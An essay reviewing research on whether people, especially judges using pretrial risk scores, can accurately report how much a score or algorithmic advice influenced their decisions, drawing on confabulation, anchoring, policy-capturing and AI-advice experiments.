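Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that the case for truthful reporting is what needs defending. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the card trick misled people about what they had chosen and they explained it as best they could, whereas a judge who explains a bail order is explaining an order she made. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little to people, although *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss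 the swaps when researchers account for attention and engagement. The useful finding for courts is that raters couldn't tell the two sets of reports apart. An appeal court reading a transcript looks for much the same signs as the raters did, but a detailed, confident explanation can be false.

### An influence that people deny

Anchoring is closer to what a risk score might do, because the influence is a number. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave some students a sticky note with an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935. These students did a task with the number, such as checking its ink colour or whether it was above 1920, and then estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students given no number guessed 221 on average. Those given one generally guessed higher, and the increase was largest among those whose task made them pay the most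 attention to it.

The researchers then asked the students how much writing down the number had affected their answers, and 79% said it had no effect. As a group, these students had guessed 322, about a hundred more than the students who had no number. The reports were still somewhat informative, since students who reported more influence also tended to have guessed higher. But Wilson and colleagues note that the students could have inferred the influence afterwards, from a guess that looked too high.

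The number still affected students' answers when the researchers offered a prize of dinner for two for the most accurate answer. Students who could win the prize on this question said that the number had influenced them less than it influenced others, while students who could win it on a different question said the opposite. Only 22 people gave these ratings, so the result is tentative. It is awkward for officials who have to defend a decision, because wanting to be accurate seems to have changed how much the students thought the number had influenced them without weakening its influence.

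In a further experiment, with 408 students, the researchers explained anchoring and asked people to avoid it. Some students learned in advance that a large number in their heads would push their estimates up, but their guesses were still well above those of students given no number. Another group heard the warning only after answering and had a chance to revise. They lowered their guesses, which had averaged 745, but not by enough. They knew which way the number had pushed them but could not tell how far. The judge who learns that the 5 in Owen's file belongs to another man also cannot tell how much to correct for it.

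These anchors were arbitrary, and in the first experiment of the series they influenced only students who said they knew little about the question. Judges know a good deal about bail, but they can't look up the chance that Owen will commit another offence. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, lists legal judgement among the many areas in which researchers have found anchoring. Unlike an arbitrary anchor, a genuine risk score carries information, so a judge may be right to move her estimate towards it, but she could still be wrong about how far she moved.

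### Looking inward for bias

The warnings persuaded students that anchors affect other people but hardly changed what they believed about themselves. Psychologists call this pattern the bias blind spot. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe how people tend to see a wide range of biases more in others than in themselves.

People fail to see their own bias partly out of vanity, but Emily Pronin also attributes this to what she calls the introspection illusion. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology*, people can consult their own thoughts and motives when they judge themselves, including whether they meant to be biased or felt biased, but they judge others by what they do. *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) found in an experiment that people gave more weight to introspection than to behaviour when they assessed their own bias, but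 not when they assessed someone else's. Because bias tends to work unconsciously, as Pronin points out in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, people who look inward and find no sign of bias have learned very little about whether they are biased.

A judge who wants to know whether a score swayed her too much will probably check whether she felt swayed, and remember that she meant to treat the score with caution. A colleague would look at her orders instead. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that people show the blind spot when they compare their own objectivity about criminal cases with other people's, so it doesn't seem to go away when the subject is legal.

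The bias blind spot doesn't make every claim of objectivity false, because some people are less biased than others. It also concerns influences that people think they should resist. A judge who considers a risk score good evidence can say without embarrassment that it influenced her. She has more reason to overlook its influence where the law limits how much she may rely on it, as in Wisconsin.

### Asking sooner and asking better

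In most of these experiments, people explained their decisions after making them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that this timing accounts for many of the failures. In their model, people can report what they are attending to and, for a while afterwards, can recall some of it. They cannot recall something they never attended to, so if they are pressed for an answer, they have to infer one. Thinking aloud during a task should therefore produce better reports than answering "why did you do that?" afterwards.

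In some simple tasks, the reasons or rules people state closely match what they do. In one study, people sorted cards and gave their reasons as they went, and the reasons fitted where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people stated a rule before placing each card, and then put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These tasks had explicit rules that people could hold in mind, which makes them easier to report on than a bail decision.

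The two sides disagree about a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and the hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in several steps did mention it. The answer had come all at once to the people who didn't, which may have left them no intermediate thoughts to remember. Nisbett and Wilson note that when Maier also gave people a useless hint beforehand, they all credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

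Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, and that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports from people interrupted mid-thought. Ericsson and Simon accept that people guess about influences they never attended to. If Owen's judge had thought aloud, she might have said "a 5, that's high, what's behind it?", which a later account could easily leave out. But she wouldn't have said how far the 5 was raising her estimate unless she was consciously calculating it.

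Experience may make it harder for people to know what influenced them. Ericsson and Simon review evidence that the steps of a task become automatic with practice and people stop noticing them, so a beginner can sometimes describe what an expert cannot. A judge who has conducted thousands of five-minute bail hearings may decide well but be unable to say much about how. Delay is another problem. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what was in front of them, and Horne made his claim about Loomis's sentence only after Loomis had asked for a new hearing.

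Newell and Shanks (2014) raised a broader objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, challenging the view that an intelligent unconscious guides many of our decisions. They argue, in part, that researchers often use poor tests of awareness. A person who answers one vague question badly may have known more than the answer showed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that weak tests limit the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence remains.

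Johansson and colleagues had already considered stricter tests for their experiment, such as making people choose on the spot between possible answers about what had happened. They expected such tests to expose more of the swaps, and thought most people would have caught the swaps immediately if they had known to look. But they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary circumstances, without being warned.

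Because of that distinction, the objection gives only limited support to a judge's testimony. If Newell and Shanks are right, the score's influence on Owen's judge may not be unconscious in any deep sense, and a careful interviewer might get her to describe it. But an appeal court has only her remarks and perhaps one general answer given months later. That is a worse test of awareness than the ones Newell and Shanks criticise.

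### How a risk score compares

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report an influence accurately when it comes easily to mind, is a plausible cause, and has few plausible rivals. A risk score meets the first two conditions far better than the position of a pair of stockings does, because it is printed on the page and everyone involved knows it is meant to inform the decision. A judge asked whether the score played any part therefore has a fair chance of answering correctly.

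People can also report an influence that did not exist because it seems plausible. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. A judge could likewise say that a risk score influenced her order when she would have made the same order without it.

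A risk score does badly on the third condition. Owen's file contains many other plausible causes of the judge's decision, and the PSA counts several of them. Even if the judge correctly remembers that the score and the other factors all favored the same decision, she has no obvious way to work out how much the score added.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished study in which sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments. Some students first learned how one person had behaved. This information had a huge effect on some guesses and none on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately in every case. An official who says that a score was "one factor among several" may likewise be giving an answer that sounds reasonable whether the score determined the decision or had no effect.

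An influence is even harder to report when it changes how other evidence looks. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had made these features seem irritating, since the students who saw the warm version mostly found the same features attractive. Owen's judge could be just as sure that his missed hearing made him look dangerous, without realizing that the score had affected how she interpreted it.

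The researchers in these experiments could measure the effects that the students were mistaken about because another group had decided without the cue or the anchor. A judge at work has no such group to compare herself with, so she is unlikely to find out if she is wrong about how a risk score influenced her.

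## When can people report their own weights accurately?

A judge has no comparison group, but researchers can check what she says about her decisions against the many decisions she has made. This method, called policy capturing, estimates the weight that each factor carries in her decisions. More recent studies, with better models, have found that many people know their own weights well, although for decades earlier studies seemed to show that people know little about them.

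### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Researchers give a person a long series of cases, usually invented, in which several factors vary, and then fit a statistical model to the decisions. The traditional choice is a linear regression:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k + e$$

Here $Y$ is the person's judgement, such as how strict a bail order should be, and each $X$ is a factor, such as the risk score or the number of past convictions. Each $b$ from $b_1$ onwards is a weight, which is how much the judgement changes when that factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant $b_0$ is the predicted judgement when every factor is zero, and $e$ is the part of the judgement the model doesn't explain. Researchers also ask the person how much each factor counted, often by having her divide 100 points among the factors. The closer her stated weights are to the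 fitted ones, the more insight she seems to have.

It is widely accepted that people have rather poor insight into their weights. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) cites reviews that support this finding, including *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971), which covered the early research. People usually claimed to use more factors than the models showed, and to weigh them more evenly. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) describes an example from 1996. Nine juvenile court judges in Ohio read 48 invented cases and decided whether a pregnant teenager was mature enough to choose an abortion without her parents' consent. The judges said that all six factors in the cases counted about equally, but in the models only two to four mattered to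 each judge.

Some of those extra factors may have been real. The models explained only 25% to 56% of the variation in the Ohio judges' answers, so they left out much of what the judges were doing. Beckstead also objects to the usual test of whether someone "used" a factor, which is whether its weight is statistically significant. A small but real weight can easily fail that test if the person has judged too few cases. The 26 psychiatrists in one study appeared to use an average of 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 symptoms when prescribing a drug, depending on how strict a test the researchers applied.

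Another possibility is that people know their weights but cannot put them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this by showing students several sets of fitted weights and asking them to pick out their own. In their 1989 study, seven of eleven students succeeded, which the researchers called "an astonishing degree of insight". In their 1992 study, 35 of 77 did. But Beckstead points out that Reilly and Doherty had printed a zero for every weight that wasn't significant, and most of the students said they had used the zeros to look for their own set. A student who remembered ignoring two factors could have found her set without knowing how much weight she gave the others.

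Doctors, too, seem to know what information they looked at better than how much it affected their decisions. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000) recorded which information 30 British family doctors looked at before deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not the influences estimated by models fitted to their decisions. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attend to. A judge who reads every risk score closely might therefore say that the scores influence her a lot, even if they hardly change her orders.

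The doctors' mistakes were also mostly overstatements of a factor's importance. In the first of Harries and colleagues' two studies, with 32 doctors, some said a factor was important when it had no significant effect in the models. When they said a factor didn't matter, it generally had no significant effect in the models either. Their denials were therefore more trustworthy than their claims of influence, which would help courts if it were also true of judges.

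### What magistrates said about bail

The English magistrates whom Dhami studied don't seem to have reported their own weights accurately. Magistrates, most of whom are not lawyers, decide whether to release people while their cases are pending. Dhami gave them invented cases with nine factors, including the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and community ties, and the prosecutor's request. The magistrates chose between unconditional bail, conditional bail and custody, and later ranked the factors by importance.

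On average, a simple rule fitted magistrates' decisions better than two models that added up all the factors. Under this rule, a magistrate looks at one factor and orders conditions or custody if it counts against the defendant. Otherwise, the magistrate may check another factor or two before granting unconditional bail. For 61 of 81 magistrates, the best version of the rule used just one factor. Only 13 of those 61 had ranked that factor first, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across all nine factors, the correlation between a magistrate's own ranking and the fitted one averaged 0.09 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.67. More experienced magistrates were no more accurate in their rankings.

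The average of 0.09 probably understates how accurately the magistrates reported their weights. A magistrate who relied on a single factor still had to rank all nine, so most of the comparison concerned factors that had made no difference. The result for the top-ranked factor is stronger evidence of inaccurate reporting, although two factors might sometimes have predicted a magistrate's decisions almost equally well.

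The magistrates also tended to rank the factors named in bail law higher than their decisions implied, and other factors, such as the defendant's age or sex and the prosecutor's request, lower. They may not have known that these other factors had influenced them, or may not have wanted to admit it. Dhami therefore treats the rankings as what magistrates were "consciously willing and able to express to others", rather than as a measure of insight. But reluctance to admit influences can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also didn't match the decisions of magistrates who had relied on the legal factors.

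JUSTICE's *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023), based on observations of 742 hearings in England, reports that magistrates rarely gave reasons, although the law on bail requires them to.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people had much more insight into how they chose. Their five studies had 1,144 participants. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these three studies used homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The third used real films, and participants later had to watch a trailer for one they had picked. A table listed the attributes, and participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start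 to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

Afterwards, participants described both their weights and their method. The researchers asked about three shortcuts:

- choosing on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving every attribute that matters the same weight
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much

Some shortcuts can be combined, so there were six methods, including the traditional one of weighing every attribute by degree and adding up the results. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices. They also let participants state their weights in three ways: by rating each attribute, by ticking those that had counted, and by naming the one that had counted most.

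The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, so they had little to remember. Without such people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films fell to 0.52.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Many knew how much each attribute had mattered, but most made at least one mistake about which of the three shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

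Before publishing the homes experiment, Morris and colleagues described it to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts did much better on method, where their average guess of 36% was almost exactly right.

### Why older studies may have found less

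Policy-capturing studies in the 1970s and 1980s generally assumed that everyone judges an option by weighting how good it is on each factor and adding up the results. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did this. Suppose Ana compares homes by counting the attributes on which each one is better, with every attribute counting equally. A regression fitted to a limited number of her choices will probably give the attributes uneven weights, partly by chance. If she truthfully says that every attribute counted equally, researchers who assume the regression is right will conclude that she lacks insight.

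This criticism applies less clearly to the magistrates, because Dhami tested whether they added up all the factors or followed a simpler rule. But Dhami then used the simpler rule for every magistrate when comparing their decisions with their rankings, including any whose decisions another model fitted better. The magistrates also had only one way to describe their weights, so anyone who had relied on a single factor could not say so.

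Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* that making more than 100 choices is tiring and probably pushes people towards choosing on one attribute. Studies that require so many choices could therefore overestimate how well people know their own weights. In their first study, 239 people each made only 14 choices between three homes, and the researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and information about the whole group. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.80 found by Morris and colleagues, who compared the attributes within each person, because Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with one another on each attribute. Still, it suggests that people with less practice have considerable but far from complete insight into their weights.

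### Better than a paid observer

A high correlation doesn't prove that people introspected, since anyone could guess that size matters to someone choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Morris and colleagues gave their observers a better chance of guessing correctly than those outsiders had. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same buttons, and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. The people who made the choices were not paid extra for accurate reports.

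The people who made the choices were still more accurate than the observers. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' correlations at about 0.63 and 0.32. They also identified their whole method correctly more often. The observers' scores show how much a person can learn by watching choices, so the difference shows that the people who made the choices knew something more.

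This extra knowledge may not have come from introspection. Someone might already know that she hates small homes and infer that size mattered. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were watching in age, race and similar respects. As a stricter test, they suggest using a subtle visual cue to change people's choices in a way they couldn't easily predict, then checking whether they can report the change. A judge would face a similar challenge if a risk score affected how she read the rest of a file, because she could not rely on what she already knew about herself.

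The good results are also compatible with the card trick in which people defended a choice they hadn't made. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) suggests that people do this when the internal signals behind a decision are weak. A slight preference for one stranger's face over another's is a weak signal, unlike a strong desire for a large home. If that is right, officials' explanations may be least reliable in close cases, where a risk score is most likely to change the outcome.

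### Nobody could tell who would be accurate

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Measures of people's attention, reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and self-reported insight did not predict accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Other differences, such as which method a person had used and how well they understood the questions, explained at most about a quarter of the variation.

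Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation came from only nine attributes, and noise makes any real predictor of accuracy harder to find. But for now, although people can often report their weights accurately, a court has no way to tell whether a particular judge can. A judge's belief that she understands how she decides is not good evidence, and neither is long service, since the experienced magistrates did no better than the others.

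### How far this carries over to risk scores

Owen's judge has some of the advantages that the people choosing homes had. The scores are printed in front of her, and if she sits in bail court every week, she has made the same kind of decision many times. But she hears other facts from the lawyers in no fixed order, and Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of influences that are presented less explicitly. Nobody has told her to notice how she decides, and although a court could easily do so, the experiments didn't test whether that instruction helps.

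The attributes of the homes also varied separately, so a participant could notice how she responded when a large home had a poor kitchen. A risk score usually rises and falls with the criminal record that goes into it. A judge therefore sees few cases in which the two support different decisions, and has little chance to notice which one she follows. This correlation also makes it harder for a researcher to estimate the score's weight from her decisions.

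Morris and colleagues caution that their results cover only choices based on preferences, such as choosing a home. Bail also depends partly on values, such as how to weigh a defendant's loss of a job against the risk of a burglary, and a judge may be able to report those values as accurately as home buyers report how much they care about kitchens. But much of a score's influence probably comes through her estimate of the risk, which is a belief about facts.

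The participants in the experiments also had no reason to misreport their weights. A participant risked nothing by saying she had chosen entirely on size, whereas a Wisconsin judge who said he had decided entirely on a COMPAS score would be admitting to something the law forbids. The magistrates favoured the factors that the law approves of in their rankings, even though they were answering a researcher rather than an appeal court.

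Finally, the participants reported their weights over 100 choices and weren't asked what they would have chosen in a particular case if an attribute had been missing. An accurate weight helps somewhat in answering that question. A judge who knows that she detains at ten points and adds two for a high score can subtract the two and check whether the total still reaches ten. But she also has to know how many points the rest of the file contributed, and that she really does decide by adding points. If the score changed how she interpreted a missed hearing, subtracting the score's two points would leave that part of its influence in the total. Morris and colleagues assumed in their models that attributes don't affect one another in this way.

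Even small errors can matter in a single case. Cash and Oppenheimer predicted which home people would choose, first from their stated weights and then from their estimated weights. The two predictions differed about 16% of the time, although people were highly confident in their stated weights. A judge's risk of error is greatest near her threshold. If the other facts about Owen came to nine points and she believes they came to ten, she will say she would have held him even without the score, when in fact she would have let him go.

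## Do people notice how far an algorithm's advice has moved them?

Several experiments have measured how far an algorithm's advice moved people and also asked them about the advice. The participants' answers are usually partly accurate but tend to miss part of the effect. However, researchers often asked about something other than influence, such as trust or helpfulness, so it is easy to read too much into the results.

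### More weight on risk

A score can make people care more about risk without raising their estimate of it. Green and Chen found this effect in an experiment with 2,140 laypeople. Asking the people who made decisions to estimate risk would have made them all think about it, including those who never saw a score, so Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different participants. Some estimated the chance that each of 40 defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and others decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants. In each group, some people saw the tool's prediction and some didn't. Green and Chen then approximated the risk that deciders perceived by using the average estimate for the same defendant from people with the same information. Other participants did the same tasks for applicants seeking government home-improvement loans, where the risk was default.

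People who saw the score decided differently from people who didn't, even when they perceived the same risk. In the bail task, each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered the estimated chance of detention from 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it from 70% to 79% for one with a perceived risk of 60%.

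In the loan task, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk. When people thought an applicant was 30% likely to default, they had a 9% chance of rejecting the applicant without the score and a 19% chance with it. The score also cut their average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which by itself should have led to many more loans. But the extra caution cancelled this out, and the rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it).

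The loan result is more convincing than the bail result. The deciders never gave their own estimates of risk, so the average estimate was used in their place. A score probably brings people's estimates closer together, which makes the average a better guide to what each decider thought. That alone could make the bail decisions look more sensitive to risk, but it wouldn't explain why people turned down more loan applicants at every level of risk.

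Afterwards, Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among four things that a judge or loan officer should value. In the bail task, people who had seen the score gave an average of 29.9 points to incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up), and those who hadn't gave 30.9. In the loan task, people who had seen the score gave an average of 39.3 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, and the others gave 41.0. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a separate question, people who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk, although they had become more attentive to risk. Green and Chen conclude that participants did not seem to recognise the change.

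They may be right, but these questions did not test that claim. Participants said how an official ought to weigh risk, not whether the score had affected their own decisions. A participant could believe that liberty matters more than risk and still know that her decisions had been stricter than that belief implies. Each participant also worked only with scores or only without them, so she had no earlier decisions to compare with. The answers do show that people's stated principles can stay the same while a score changes their decisions. A judge's sincere explanation of how she weighs risk is therefore weak evidence about whether a score has changed the way she does it.

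### "I would have judged the same"

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked people whether they would have decided the same without the advice they received, the question Scott Horne answered in *Loomis*. Participants read one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before judging whether the action was right, participants read an answer from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued both ways when the researchers rephrased their question. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

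The advice influenced people's judgements whichever label it carried, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it.

The researchers couldn't check any one person's answer, because nobody judged the same dilemma with and without advice. But chance had determined who read which argument, so the two groups should have had much the same views to begin with. Let $D_i(0)$ be the judgement that person $i$ would have made without advice, with 1 for approving of the sacrifice and 0 for disapproving. Random assignment means that, apart from chance differences,

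$$E[D_i(0) \mid \text{advice for}] = E[D_i(0) \mid \text{advice against}],$$

where $E$ stands for the average in each group. Now let $R_i$ be what person $i$ says the judgement would have been. If everyone is right, $R_i$ equals $D_i(0)$ for each person, so the average of $R_i$ should also be the same in both groups. If it clearly differs, some people must be wrong about what they would have done.

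Suppose that 60 of 100 people who read the argument for pushing the stranger approve of pushing him, and 30 of 100 who read the argument against it do. If they all knew how they would have judged without the advice, enough of them would say "I would have judged differently" to make the two figures about equal. In the experiment, too few people said so. The judgements participants said they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read, in both dilemmas and under both labels. The 80% figure alone doesn't show this, since many of those people were surely right that they would have judged the same. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice, which looks like the bias blind spot again.

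This study directly tests a counterfactual claim, but the way it selected participants is a serious weakness. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people and analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and what it had advised. Someone who had forgotten the advice may have guessed that it agreed with their own view. If so, the analysis kept more people who agreed with the advice than people who disagreed, and the two groups' initial views were no longer the same. That would exaggerate both the influence of the advice and people's failure to notice it. Still, the finding fits the anchoring experiments, in which students who denied any influence had guessed far higher than those who saw no number.

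### Helpful, trusted or influential

A source can change people's minds even if they aren't impressed by it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each one and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Participants answered first after reading the product description, then after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four reviews, and finally after reading the other. The researchers measured a source's influence by how far it moved the answers in the direction it favoured. Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide.

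People tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, though the correlations were only about 0.22 to 0.25. In about two-thirds of cases, their rankings correctly showed whether the AI summary or the reviews had influenced them more. When they were wrong, they usually underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had the stronger influence in about 28%.

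The direction of this error is more certain than its size. Wang and colleagues report that the summary had more influence in roughly 28% of all cases, but they give the same figure for cases in which it had more influence and people ranked it lower. If both figures were correct, people would never have ranked the summary higher when it had influenced them more, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

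People can call a source unhelpful without denying that it influenced them. A shopper who already likes a camera because of the AI summary may find the reviews helpful because they reassure her, even if they don't change her answer. The summaries also had much more effect when people saw them before reading any reviews. Someone who later ranks the summary last may mean only that she learned more from the reviews.

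In an experiment on investment advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values but kept the recommendation and evidence the same. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%.

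The people who got tailored arguments were more influenced, and they also said they felt more influenced. Yet they didn't rate the AI detectably higher on any of seven measures, including correctness, intelligence and trust. If the researchers had asked only what people thought of the AI, they would have missed the effect. The result is good evidence that people can notice an algorithm's influence when someone asks about it directly, but because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show that individuals knew how far the AI had moved them.

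Doctors' opinions of an AI tool can also fail to reflect how much it influences them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but how useful the doctors said they found its explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them. However, adding explanations to the suggestions did not increase their effect, so there may have been little extra influence for the doctors to notice.

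Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a stronger correlation (0.425), but it is between people's trust in an AI system and how often they accepted its verdicts, not between stated and actual reliance. They gave 208 people the system's verdicts on eight factual claims, then measured trust with a questionnaire after the task. Its statements covered such things as the system's honesty and whether participants would feel comfortable acting on its information. Participants also said what they had based each decision on, and named the AI's verdict 41% of the time, but the researchers did not use those answers to calculate the correlation. Accepting a verdict also isn't the same as being influenced by it, because participants could read the evidence and might have reached the same verdict alone.

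The correlation of 0.425 also conflicts with other figures in the same paper. The sample consisted of three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and agreement within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar average trust and agreement, so combining them could hardly produce a clearly positive correlation. At least one of these results is probably a mistake, and the 0.425 shouldn't be relied on much until someone explains the discrepancy.

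### Influence without agreement

Counting how often people accept advice also misses those who reject it but still move towards it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect among 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The treatments combined different amounts of fluid with different uses of drugs that raise blood pressure, so the researchers could arrange them on a grid and measure how close each choice was to the AI's advice. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

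A single recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it exactly from 8.0% to 26.8%. When the recommendation was poor, the share of decisions one step away from it on the grid also rose, from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this could be due to chance. Adjusting the advice seems to have served patients well. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose the treatment that an expert panel judged best in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

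A physician who chose a treatment close to the one an AI recommended could truthfully say that she hadn't followed the AI, even though she might never have considered that treatment without the advice. Her choice would also count as an override, meaning a decision that departs from a tool's recommendation.

After each case, the researchers asked physicians whether the AI had influenced their thinking in any of eight ways. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. One physician wrote of spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". That kind of influence would be hard to detect by comparing the advice with the treatment.

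These accounts only partly match the measured effects. Physicians who saw a single recommendation reported more influence than those who saw a list of options, but the list shifted choices towards the treatments it named by 22.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for the single recommendation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the list named two or three treatments and so gave physicians more chances to match it. Sivaraman and colleagues also report the physicians' accounts only by type of advice and don't compare them with each physician's own choices, so we can't tell how many physicians judged the AI's influence correctly.

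### A lower bar for evidence

An algorithm can change how people judge without changing how often they are right, so people who track only their own results can miss its influence. Benk and Miller (2026) found this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people a series of word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present in each one. Some people worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

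Benk and Miller separated how well people could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart from how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Let $H$ be the share of puzzles containing the theme in which a person correctly says yes, and $F$ the share of puzzles without it in which she wrongly says yes. Then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right].$$

$Z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means she is better at telling the puzzles apart, and a lower $c$ means she says yes on less evidence.

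The same measures can describe bail decisions. One judge might detain 69% of the defendants who would have committed another offence if released and 31% of those who wouldn't have. Another might detain 84% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both judges have a $d'$ of about 1, and if the two groups of defendants are equally large, both are right a little more than two-thirds of the time. But $c$ is 0 for the first judge and about −0.5 for the second, who jails many more people who would not have committed another offence.

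In the experiment, $c$ was 0.19 lower for people who saw the AI's recommendations than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendations came with explanations. Their overall accuracy was about the same. When the AI helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer, $c$ was not clearly different from when people worked alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the puzzles apart, but their $c$ was no different.

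Measures of accuracy don't reveal the bias named in the paper's title. Participants may have noticed it, but Benk and Miller don't report asking them. A lower $c$ also isn't necessarily a bias. People working alone were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present, and those given a recommendation may have reasonably treated the AI's "yes" as extra evidence.

Feedback can at least help people decide how much to trust an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with chatbots. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the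 time, no less often than the one that was always right. Judges get little feedback of this kind. For example, if Owen's judge detains him, she will never learn whether he would have come back to court.

### What people tend to leave out

As a group, people can often tell that advice affected them when researchers ask directly, but individuals' answers are much less reliable. Their opinions of a source's quality or helpfulness are even weaker evidence of its influence. An official's statement about a risk score is therefore some evidence of whether the score influenced her, but it can't establish how much.

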